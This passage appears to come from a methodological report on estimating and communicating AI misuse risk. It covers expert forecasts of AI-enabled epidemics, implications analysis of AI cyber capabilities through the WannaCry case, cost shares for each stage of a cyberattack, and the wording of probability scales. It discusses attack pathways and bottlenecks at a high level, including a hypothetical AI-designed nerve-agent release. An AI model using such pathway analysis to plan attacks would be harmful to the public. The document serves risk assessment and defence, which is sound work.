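Six specialists and five superforecasters went through the model and entered their own estimates. Righetti deliberately chose specialists who disagreed with one another. He advised everyone to spend about five hours on the task, and paid the specialists $1,000 and the superforecasters $400.

The group's medians were close to his, but this is weaker support than it seems because the reviewers had read his draft, including his reasoning, and people tend to stay close to a number they have just seen. The medians also don't show the large differences between reviewers. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The reviewers were less certain about questions further removed from the laboratory. Their typical range spanned a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the probability of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths.

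Several reviewers doubted that they could estimate operational success separately from laboratory success. One complained that errors compound from step to step, and wrote, "I lose track of what I think as I work through". To allow for such doubts, Righetti asked for a final estimate of each outcome, which could differ from the model's, and several people gave one that did.

### Asking forecasters for the whole answer

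Researchers can also ask people for the final probability directly instead of calculating it with a model. Williams, Righetti and colleagues surveyed 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the Forecasting Research Institute (*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 2025). According to the institute's summary, they asked for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and then how that probability would change if AI reached various levels of ability by early 2026.

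The median expert put the probability at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if governments and companies also adopted strong protection of AI models against misuse and compulsory checks on customers who order synthetic DNA. By these estimates, the two safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. However, the 0.4% estimate assumes stricter controls than exist today, because the first safeguard included a rule that the most advanced models must be closed-weight, and open-weight models now follow the best closed ones within months.

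Most respondents didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so when the researchers tested it in April 2025. This result doesn't show that the risk had risen to 1.5%. Respondents who imagined AI passing the test years early may also have imagined faster progress in everything else, and based their answer on both. The test may also be easier to pass, or less relevant to real laboratory work, than they had supposed.

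A later survey suggests that forecasters didn't draw that conclusion either. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after o3 had passed the test. They asked how likely a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was in 2028. The median answer was again 0.3%, although this survey defined the outbreak slightly more broadly. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

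The same people predicted the outcome of the 2025 laboratory trial, and 65 of them answered again three months later, after learning the result. AI had helped novices less than most forecasters expected. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 did not change it and nine raised it, and the median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their answers also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so the agreement may partly reflect imitation.

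| Source | Event | Baseline | Condition | Estimate if the condition holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | Attack by up to five people, over 10,000 deaths, in a year | 0.15% | AI crosses both thresholds | 1.05% |
| Williams and colleagues | Any human-caused epidemic, over 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | AI matches the best virologists on a test | 1.5% |
| Williams and colleagues | The same | 0.3% | AI lets half of non-experts make an influenza virus | 1.25%, or 0.4% with safeguards |
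| Parry and colleagues | Any human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.3% | A new trial finds 25% success with AI and 5% without | 0.7% |

The baselines are similar, but they describe different events. "Human-caused" includes laboratory leaks, which Righetti excludes, while his estimate also counts smaller epidemics because its death threshold is lower. The studies also aren't independent. Righetti helped write the 2025 survey and used its answers for several of his inputs, although he says he hadn't seen its overall median when he made his own estimate.

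Righetti's model and the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues differ most on how much a trial result should matter. In the model, a gain of ten percentage points contributes to a sevenfold increase in risk, while the forecasters only about doubled their estimate for a gain of 20 points. Laboratory accidents probably explain some of the difference, because helping novices wouldn't greatly change the number of leaks from professional laboratories. The forecasters may also have doubted that more novices with the skill would mean many more attacks.

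### The case against putting a number on it

The first objection is that there is too little evidence. Nobody has caused an epidemic in the way Righetti describes, so there is no observed frequency to check his estimate against. Analysts using similar methods can also reach very different results. Righetti cites Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, who both modelled nuclear terrorism and came to opposite views of how serious it was.

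Expert surveys don't solve the problem of estimating an attack's probability. In 2005 the US senator Richard Lugar published a survey in which experts put the chance of an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five years at about 50%. The catastrophe they feared didn't happen. Critics often cite the survey as a failure, but a single outcome can't prove that, because an event with a probability of 50% fails to happen half the time. If one expert had said 50% and another 5%, five years without an attack would favour the second estimate by only 0.95 ÷ 0.50, or 1.9 to one. Whether an attack occurred also depends on the definition, since a loose definition of a chemical attack would include the lorries carrying chlorine that insurgents exploded in Iraq in 2007.

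In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, between 2025 and 2030. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks overlap, so the combined chance is less extreme, and a loss of $100 billion is far more likely than a million deaths. Even so, experts who rate risks one by one may not notice what their answers imply together.

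Agreement among experts doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate, especially when the experts are AI models. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) asks human experts what value each part of a risk model would take at different levels of AI ability, and puts the same questions to language models acting as experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that most models put that risk between about 4% and 16%, while the answers of 1,321 AI researchers ranged from 0% to 70% even without the most extreme tenth. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so a hundred matching answers may contain little more information than one.

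Even plentiful data would not answer Brown and Cox's objection that attackers investigate their options before choosing. Brown and Cox (2011) add, in reply to Ezell and colleagues, that when an attacker knows things that analysts don't, the probability of his actions may not be defined in terms of what the analysts know.

A person may attempt an attack only after learning that a certain AI model gives reliable advice. An analyst who anticipates this can estimate the chance that the model is reliable and the chance that the person finds out. Otherwise, the analyst's figure for intent is just an average of past cases from before the model existed. Righetti's risk model is open to this criticism. He doubles intent among science graduates by hand when AI improves, without evidence that doubling is right. He also doesn't model attackers who give up on a virus and choose a bomb.

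### The replies

Defenders of numerical estimates mostly accept that the evidence is poor. They argue that a number with stated assumptions is still better than a word such as "serious", because other people can see which assumptions they disagree with. Suppose one analyst puts the annual probability at 0.05% and another at 1.2%. Using Righetti's model, they might discover that they agree about everything except how many biologists want to cause an epidemic. They would then know that another laboratory trial couldn't settle their dispute. Intelligence agencies might help, since they may have records of plots that never became public.

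This reply works only if the critic disputes one of the inputs. If she thinks attackers would respond to defences in ways the model leaves out, changing the six values won't capture her objection. She needs a different model, such as the two-level kind that Cox recommended. Brown and Cox's objection is therefore strongest when someone uses the estimate to decide which target or route to protect. It is weaker when the estimate is used to judge whether a broad kind of attack has become more likely, because attackers who switch routes may still count towards the same total.

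The second reply is that people who refuse to give a number act on one anyway. Suppose a safeguard would cost $30 million a year and halve the chance of an epidemic that would do $100 billion in damage. It breaks even at an annual probability of 0.06%, since 0.0006 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $30 million. An official who rejects it as too expensive has acted as if the probability were lower. Officials therefore can't avoid the question, but that doesn't make any particular estimate reliable. The official in this example needs to know only whether the probability is above 0.06%, and Righetti's baseline interval, which starts at 0.02%, doesn't quite settle that.

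Analysts can also avoid false precision by using broad probability bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends bands that each cover a factor of ten for new or very rare events. It also calls for assessors to record the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. Bands reflect the uncertainty better, but they can hide important changes. If one band runs from 0.1% to 1% and the next from 1% to 10%, the rise in the reviewers' estimate from 0.1% to 0.6% stays within the first band, although Righetti's own two estimates fall into different bands.

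### What can be scored

Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs is an impractical way to check forecasts like these. If one analyst puts the annual probability at 0.15% and another at 1.05%, ten years without an attack would favour the first forecast by only about 1.1 to one. It would take roughly 250 years without an attack to favour it by ten to one, and AI, biology and medicine would have changed radically long before then.

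Forecasts about the steps leading to an attack are much easier to check. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 5.2% of novices succeeded with AI and 6.6% without it. The median virologist had expected 40% and 30%. Superforecasters came closer, with forecasts of 16% and 8%, though their greater accuracy could be partly luck, since the comparison involved only 17 virologists and one trial. But a policymaker who had relied on the virologists' forecasts would have overestimated both what novices could do and how much AI helped them.

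Forecasters expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did, but they overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. The results so far therefore don't show a simple bias towards alarm or complacency. They suggest that forecasters expected practical help to rise more closely with test scores than it did.

Forecasters who accurately predict the steps of an attack may still misjudge the probability of the attack itself. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial put the risk of an outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, and lowered it to 0.10% after seeing the result. Their accuracy is a reason to give their forecasts about laboratory skill somewhat more weight, but it isn't evidence of how well they judge terrorists' intentions, the input that matters most in Righetti's model.

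Researchers could score forecasts for more of the chain by asking about events that happen often enough to count. They could ask how many people prosecutors will charge each year with seeking biological weapons, when a government will make DNA screening compulsory, and what the success rate will be in the next laboratory trial. The forecasters in the last survey expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

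They could also pool many rare events. If a forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 500 unrelated events, about five of them should happen. If 30 happen, she generally sets low probabilities too low, which no single event could have shown. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a related test that should be possible by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use questions from a large forecasting tournament to find out whether people who forecast well over a year or two also do so over five to eight years.

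## How are the implications of a new AI capability traced?

Suppose a forecaster says there is a 30% chance that, by the end of next year, a company will release an open-weight model that hacks as well as a professional. Even if the forecast is good, hospitals, insurers and the police need to know how the release would affect them before they can prepare. An analyst who studies implications assumes the development happens and traces the steps by which it would affect attackers, defenders and society.

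Tracing the implications of a new AI capability means comparing what would happen with and without its release. In an invented example, there is a 60% chance that more than 100 American hospitals will lose access to their records for at least a day if a company releases a model, and a 45% chance if it doesn't. The release therefore adds 15 percentage points, however likely the release is. An estimate of the overall likelihood of the outage has to include the chance of release. If that chance is 30%, the overall likelihood is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 45% = 49.5%.

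The implications of a new capability also go beyond severity, because a new model may change who attacks and how often, as well as how much harm each attack does. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list impact factors that cover the attackers' side of these changes, but not how society responds.

### Implications analysis

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of work "implications analysis" and applies the term mainly to AI-enabled cyberattacks. Existing methods, such as the standard scoring system for software flaws, help analysts judge how easily someone could exploit a flaw, but not what would happen afterwards, for example to patients in a hospital that was attacked. The agenda, led by Irregular and RAND, draws on the views of more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts. They ranked implications analysis eighth for cost-effectiveness but did not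 place it among the ten most important priorities.

The agenda divides the work into three phases, which can overlap:

- **Foundations.** Researchers identify the missing capabilities that hold attackers back, trace how past operations affected society, and record those operations in a shared dataset.
- **Models.** They use this evidence to map pathways from capabilities to outcomes, explore the pathways in scenarios and choose warning signs.
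- **Application.** Officials and developers use the models to decide which capabilities to test first and at what level of capability to act.

Gekker and colleagues want analysts to consider states, criminals, terrorists and politically motivated hackers separately, because the same capability can lead to different outcomes depending on who uses it. A spy agency may keep a software exploit secret for years to protect its access, while a criminal gang may use it on as many victims as possible before suppliers fix the flaw.

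Many links between cyber capabilities and social outcomes may be associations rather than cause and effect. If hospital outages rise after a model's release, the model may be the cause, or gangs may have turned to hospitals because banks improved their defences. Analysts can't observe the same year without the model, so they have to reason about what would have happened otherwise and make structured comparisons, for example between hospitals that use the affected software and similar hospitals that don't.

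The authors disclose that two of them co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. The company sells testing and auditing to AI companies and governments, and the agenda recommends more of both. RAND gave the disclosure to independent reviewers and asked them to check whether these commercial interests had influenced the recommendations. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop, which is a reason for caution about the rankings, but the interests matter less for the method because anyone can try it on a past case.

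### The WannaCry attack

Gekker and colleagues use the example of WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers and demanded a ransom. On 12 May 2017 it hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the United Kingdom's public spending watchdog. The attack didn't involve AI, but it is useful here because investigators have documented most of the steps between the capability and the harm.

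Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* explains that the attackers used exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency, and that Microsoft had released an update on 14 March to fix the flaw. The theft was already public.

The attackers' aims are less certain. In 2018 US prosecutors charged a North Korean programmer and alleged that a state-sponsored group had created WannaCry. In *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, the US Department of Justice also blames the group for stealing $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and attacking Sony Pictures in retaliation for a film. The US Treasury Secretary said North Korea used cyberattacks to raise illicit revenue. Prosecutors have not proved these accusations in court.

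The National Health Service (NHS) wasn't the specific target, but many of its computers lacked Microsoft's update. The NHS's technology body had sent out urgent alerts in March and April. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, rather than the obsolete Windows XP. Better-managed firewalls would have protected even the computers without the update. The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and the quality of a trust's leadership, so the simple explanation that badly run hospitals suffered most has little support. (A trust is an NHS organisation that runs hospitals or other services.)

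The WannaCry ransomware locked 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts out of their devices. Another 46 reported disruption although they didn't count as infected, in some cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. An analyst who traced only the infections would have missed more than half of those affected. NHS England estimated that hospitals cancelled more than 19,000 appointments. Five emergency departments sent patients elsewhere.

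The damage would probably have been worse if a security researcher hadn't activated a "kill switch" that evening, which stopped the program from locking more devices. NHS England believes this is why 29 of the 34 locked-out trusts were in two regions that the program had reached early in the day.

An analyst can test each link by asking what would have happened without it. Gekker and colleagues include the maturing of Bitcoin among the factors that turned a leaked exploit into a global disruption. Bitcoin gave the WannaCry attackers a way to collect money, so without it they might never have attacked. But the harm to hospitals didn't depend on anyone paying. The National Audit Office heard of no NHS organisation that paid, and The Register's *WannaCrypt victims paid out over $140k in Bitcoin to get files unscrambled* (2017) counted only 338 payments worldwide, worth about $142,000. Tom's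 Hardware's *WannaCry Attackers Empty Their Bitcoin Wallets With Roughly $145,000 Inside* notes that NotPetya, an attack the following month, seemed meant more to destroy data than to collect ransoms. Attackers who want destruction don't need a payment system, so Bitcoin looks less essential than the stolen exploit or the missing updates.

A structured comparison can separate an effect from a coincidence. In *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) compared infected trusts with the others. They found that infected hospitals had admitted about 6% fewer patients a day, and they valued the lost activity at £5.9 million. Total hospital activity in England was close to normal during the week of the attack, so the total alone could have hidden the attack's effect.

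Ghafur and colleagues found no difference in deaths in emergency departments, but they acknowledge that this is a crude measure of harm to patients. The cancellations included at least 139 urgent appointments for people with possible cancer. The evidence supports a chain from the stolen exploit to cancelled care, but it neither establishes nor rules out a further link to deaths.

Ghafur and colleagues also calculated that the lost activity would have been worth £35 million if WannaCry had infected every trust and affected them all equally. That assumption may not hold, because other hospitals took in some of the patients whom infected hospitals turned away, which would have been impossible if every hospital had lost its computers at once. Harm that is small when an attack hits a few organisations can therefore grow faster than the number of victims.

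### Which stages of an attack are costly?

The stolen exploit saved the attackers from finding an unknown flaw themselves, which is usually slow and expensive. Finding such a flaw is a bottleneck, a step that limits what attackers can do. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) set out Google DeepMind's method for finding bottlenecks and testing whether AI removes them. They argue that the main cyber risk from advanced AI is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or skill needed for the most demanding stages of an attack.

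Their method begins with seven typical kinds of attack, including phishing and malware, which they chose after studying more than 12,000 cases in which people tried to use AI in cyberattacks. They compare this set to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. The analyst then finds the bottlenecks in each kind of attack, tests how far an AI model reduces the resources needed to overcome them, and combines the results into a score for the model.

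To check where the bottlenecks were, ten security experts at Google estimated the working days and expenses that a Google security expert of median skill would need for each stage of repeating 13 major attacks, including WannaCry, without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into money and counted a stage as a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the total cost.

| Stage of the attack | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
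|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation (preparing the malicious code) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing or locking files) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

If a stage takes a share *s* of an attack's total cost and AI divides that stage's cost by *k*, the attack costs 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of what it did before. The saving can't exceed *s*, however good the AI is. For an attack with the average shares in the table, making installation free would save about 3% of the total cost, and making weaponisation free would save about 36%.

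An invented example shows what this means for a gang that attacks hospitals:

| Stage | Cost without AI | AI makes research free | AI makes breaking in 90% cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the hospital | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Breaking in | $28,000 | $28,000 | $2,800 |
| Locking the records | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Collecting and laundering the ransom | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
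| **Total** | **$50,000** | **$48,000** | **$24,800** |

With $1 million to spend, the gang can afford 20 attacks without AI. If AI makes the research free, the gang still can't afford a 21st, but if AI makes break-ins cheaper, it can afford 40. Cheaper break-ins also change what defenders should do. Laundering rises from 16% of the cost of an attack to 32%, so when police make laundering more expensive, the cost of an attack rises by twice the percentage it would have before.

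Factors other than money can also limit the number of attacks. If the gang has one trusted negotiator who can deal with 25 victims a year, cheaper break-ins will raise its attacks from 20 a year to 25, not 40. A stage that costs an expert very little may also be impossible for a beginner, so automating it could let beginners carry out attacks.

The Google estimates measure what an attack would cost a skilled Google employee, so they don't capture these differences. They also depend heavily on a few cases. Where the "actions on objectives" stage was a bottleneck, its estimated cost averaged $525,000, but the average falls to $16,500 without the 2020 SolarWinds attack. The shares have probably changed since 2025. GPT-6.2 Astra's cheap takeover of AISI's hardest test network suggests that the technical stages can now be very cheap for anyone with an equally capable model without safeguards.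 The bottlenecks may then be getting such a model, avoiding alert defenders and collecting the money.

### Consequences that nobody has listed

Carpenter and colleagues propose a process called dark speculation for finding consequences that have no precedent. They distinguish events that people have observed, events they have only imagined, and events nobody has yet thought of. The purpose is to imagine more of the third kind, so that someone can estimate their probability and cost.

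The idea comes partly from American terrorism insurance. A government programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical attacks, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive material over Atlanta. The description gives the street corner, time and wind direction so that every insurer assesses the same event.

For AI, each round would work as follows:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
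2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency combines the estimates into a new figure for the risk.
5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

The people who write the stories don't estimate the probabilities, so a sceptical underwriter can give a frightening story a very low probability. A good story also includes points at which someone could have prevented the disaster. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. The terrorist needs access to a laboratory, so security agencies could respond to a suspicious request to an AI model by checking laboratories' supplies.

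Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how much an analyst underestimates risk by not speculating. Suppose a kind of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ each time, so the expected loss is λξ a year. If an analyst who doesn't speculate has a probability π of noticing this risk anyway, her estimate will on average be too low by (1 − π)λξ. With invented values of λ = 0.02, ξ = $5 billion and π = 0.3, the expected loss is $100 million a year and she underestimates it by $70 million on average.

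This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. If the story frightened them into tripling the probability, they would estimate $300 million a year, which is further from the truth than the other analyst's $30 million. Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger and expect independent underwriters to reduce it, but haven't shown that real underwriters would.

Several other parts of the proposal are also unproved. Nobody can compare an estimated loss with the real one if the catastrophe never happens. Writers may favour dramatic or familiar stories. The basic model treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack may inspire others, and a power failure can disrupt hospitals and banks. Malicious readers might learn from the published stories. Carpenter and colleagues think trying dark speculation is the best way to find out whether it is useful.

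### Can a long enough chain reach any outcome?

The main objection to tracing implications is that an imaginative analyst can connect almost any AI model to almost any disaster. For example, a better coding model helps gangs attack hospitals, the closures anger the public, who bring down the government, and the next government starts a war. Because each step seems possible, the ending can seem possible too. Adding detail makes the story more vivid but can only make it less probable. If a story has eight steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has only about a 17% chance of happening (0.8⁸).

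Gekker and colleagues tell analysts to distinguish what a capability could do in theory from what it has done in real operations, and to "resist overstating threats". One way to follow this advice is to attach a condition and a probability to each link. The table does this for the release of the open-weight hacking model, using invented figures. The outcome is that the number of American hospitals losing their records for at least 24 hours doubles within a year.

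| Link | Probability if the earlier links hold | Sign that the link is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals get the model working without safeguards within three months | 95% | Forum users complain that the altered versions work badly |
| Gangs use it in at least a quarter of their break-ins | 60% | Investigators trace nearly all break-ins to methods that don't involve it |
| Gangs attempt at least 50% more attacks on hospitals | 50% | Insurers see the increase in other industries |
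| Most hospitals still take more than a week to install critical updates | 70% | Scans show that most install them within a week |
| Long outages double | 60% | Hospitals restore their records from backups the same day |

The probability of the whole chain is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 12%. The figures are guesses, but writing them out shows which ones matter to the result. A critic who thinks gangs would prefer other targets can lower the third figure from 0.5 to 0.2, which reduces the total to about 5%.

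An outcome can be probable even if one chain leading to it is improbable, because other chains may lead to the same outcome. For example, outages might double because hospitals shut down their own systems in alarm, as some NHS trusts did in 2017. If these other chains add three percentage points, the probability that outages double is 15%. If outages would have a 5% chance of doubling without the release, the release accounts for only ten of those 15 points.

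Rival chains of events can also lead to the opposite outcome. Software suppliers could use the same model to find and fix flaws before gangs exploit them, so outages might fall. Or gangs might adopt the model and gain little, because their main difficulty is getting paid. Assigning probabilities to all three outcomes, such as 15% for a doubling, 20% for a fall and 65% for something in between, keeps an analyst from treating the most alarming one as the only possibility.

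The analyst should include defenders' responses in the chain itself as well as in the alternative chains. The fourth link in the table depends on what hospitals do after the release, and a government could change it by paying for faster updates. Attackers may respond by switching to stolen passwords, so the analyst has to revisit the earlier links whenever she changes a later one.

Indicators are observable signs, named in advance, that help show whether the expected chain of events is happening. Gekker and colleagues suggest looking for signs that attackers are developing a capability, spreading it or preparing to use it. An analyst who looks only for confirmation will usually find some, so signs that a step in the chain is not happening are just as important.

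A good indicator is much more likely to appear if the predicted chain of events is happening than if it isn't. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that gangs have adopted the model. Boasts on criminal forums might have a 90% chance of appearing if gangs have adopted it and a 70% chance if they haven't, so seeing the boasts raises her estimate only to 56%. A confirmed break-in using the model might have a 60% chance of appearing if they have adopted it and a 10% chance if they haven't, so seeing one would raise her estimate from 50% to 86%.

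Tracing implications also requires someone to collect the information. Before WannaCry, the NHS's technology body had inspected the cyber security of 88 trusts and none had passed, but the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether trusts had followed its advice. An analyst in April 2017 could have known about the stolen exploits, the available update and the poor inspection results, but she couldn't have learned from the department how many trusts had installed the update.

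## How should a judgement and its uncertainty be worded?

An analyst can estimate a probability carefully and still fail to convey it to the reader. In March 1951 American intelligence agencies told their government that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked what odds the phrase stood for. Sherman Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

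Kent sat on the board that had overseen the estimate, so he asked the other members what probability of attack they had meant by the agreed phrase. Each had a different figure in mind, ranging from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague drew up a chart of five terms. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" 30% and "almost certainly not" 7%, each with a margin on either side. They had first tried eleven terms, but decided the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. Kent wanted analysts to reserve the word "possible", without any modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate.

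He also noticed that "could" has two meanings. "The Soviets could develop a certain radar" may mean that they have the capability, or only that it might happen. "Criminals could use AI to shut down a hospital" is ambiguous in the same way. If trials support a finding about capability, the analyst can write that a gang of five with a certain model has the skills and tools to shut down a hospital. If the analyst is making a forecast instead, the sentence needs to include a probability.

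### The American and British scales

Official scales now do what Kent's chart was meant to do. American agencies follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British equivalent, the Probability Yardstick.

| American term | Range | Nearest British term | Approximate range |
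|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

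American intelligence analysts call an event with a 42% probability "unlikely", while British analysts call it a "realistic possibility". The British scale has gaps between its bands and no term for a probability of exactly 50%. The United Nations' climate panel reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, so it would call an 85% chance "likely", while American intelligence analysts would call it "very likely".

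These differences matter most when several countries write an assessment together. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned in June 2026 that advanced AI models were likely to increase cyber risk. Readers can't turn that "likely" into a number without knowing whose scale the agencies used.

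Analysts don't always use the scales, even in the agencies that the scales were written for. A writer in The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of American assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the official framework, and calls it "restrictive and cumbersome". The writer says analysts are "quite unlikely" to use the scale, meaning less than 30% of the time. The American scale has neither that term nor a dividing line at 30%, so the writer had to define the phrase, which is some reason to have a standard scale.

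### Likelihood and confidence

Analytic confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. It is separate from the probability of the event. For example, suppose you have a fair coin and a trick coin that has either two heads or two tails, with no way to tell which. The chance of heads on the first toss is 50% for both. If that toss lands heads, the chance of heads on the second toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 100% for the trick coin. The initial 50% judgement was stable for the fair coin, but for the trick coin it was likely to change as soon as any evidence arrived.

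British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based on the information they have, how rigorously they have analysed it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The last of these will often lower confidence in assessments of AI misuse, however good the sources are, because new models appear every few months.

The table shows four ways to word one judgement about whether a gang will use an AI model to lock a British hospital's patient records for more than 24 hours during 2027. The evidence is invented.

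| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **High likelihood** | Such an attack is highly likely. Confidence is high, because investigators confirmed several in each of the past three years and the gangs are still active. | Such an attack is highly likely. Confidence is low, because the only evidence is one informant's account of a gang's plans. |
| **Low likelihood** | Such an attack is highly unlikely. Confidence is high, because gangs made dozens of attempts last year and hospitals restored their records within hours each time. | Such an attack is highly unlikely. Confidence is low, because nobody has reported one, but hospitals seldom investigate whether intruders used AI. |

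A hospital director should prepare for an attack given either version in the top row. Given the low-confidence one, she should also try to find out more about the informant before signing a ten-year contract. The bottom right version is the easiest to misread, because "highly unlikely" sounds reassuring even when the analyst knows very little.

Each version puts likelihood and confidence in separate sentences, as ODNI requires of American analysts who state a confidence level. When the two are combined, as in "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely", a hurried reader may remember the word "high" but not what it described.

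A confidence rating also needs a reason. According to a study from the National Intelligence University, the American estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons programmes, which was badly wrong, used confidence language without explaining it. Readers who know that a rating rests on a single informant can at least ask who the informant is.

### What readers understand

Kent's colleagues disagreed about what the wording meant even though they were professionals who had worked on the text together, and other readers disagree too. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey that accompanied Kent's article, found general agreement about "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms.

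Later experiments tested whether an official scale helps. In one, 924 people read statements online that used the American terms and gave the probabilities they thought the terms meant. Some saw the official range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click to open a table of all the ranges, or move the mouse over a term to see its range, and a control group had no guide. The answers matched the official ranges 66% of the time when the numbers were in the text, compared with 32% in the control group. Neither the table nor the pop-up made a substantial difference.

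In experiments with a similar purpose, participants read sentences from the climate panel's reports and gave a lowest, best and highest estimate for each. Researchers then compiled a scale from what readers took the words to mean. In one version, "likely" covered 45% to 65%, although the panel uses it for anything above 66%. An organisation would therefore have to change its definitions to match ordinary usage, and the British government says it chose its terms and ranges partly to do so.

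The participants were members of the public, who may differ from a minister's staff who read such reports every week and may learn the scale. But many assessments of AI misuse are public documents for hospital managers and company directors, who may read one a year. Printing the scale once near the front probably helps these readers little, and putting the numbers beside each judgement adds only a few characters.

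Words can also suggest what to do. "There is some chance of an attack" and "an attack is unlikely" might both describe a probability of 30%, but the first draws attention to the attack and the second to its absence. Kent warned that calling an important event with a 30% chance "improbable" would probably sound more negative than the analyst intended.

### Are numbers too precise?

The British government says it prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% could look more exact than it is. In the 1950s or early 1960s, one of Kent's colleagues likewise accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision".

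Forecasting tournaments can be used to test whether the difference between a forecaster's 60% and her 70% is meaningful. If it isn't, rounding both to the same figure should do no harm. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and co-authors (2018) rounded 888,328 forecasts of geopolitical events to coarse categories, including the ones that American intelligence analysts use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss wasn't confined to extreme probabilities or very short-range questions.

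The result shows that forecasters who answer many well-defined questions can distinguish probabilities more finely than seven categories allow. It is weaker evidence about AI misuse, where questions are often new and forecasters get little feedback. An analyst who has never forecast a certain kind of attack may have no real basis for choosing 60% over 70%.

Verbal categories lose the most information at the bottom of the scale, where many of the worst threats are. Righetti estimates the annual probability of an epidemic at 0.15% before AI becomes much more helpful and 1.05% after. Both are a "remote chance" on the British scale, so a minister who received only the words would not learn of the sevenfold rise.

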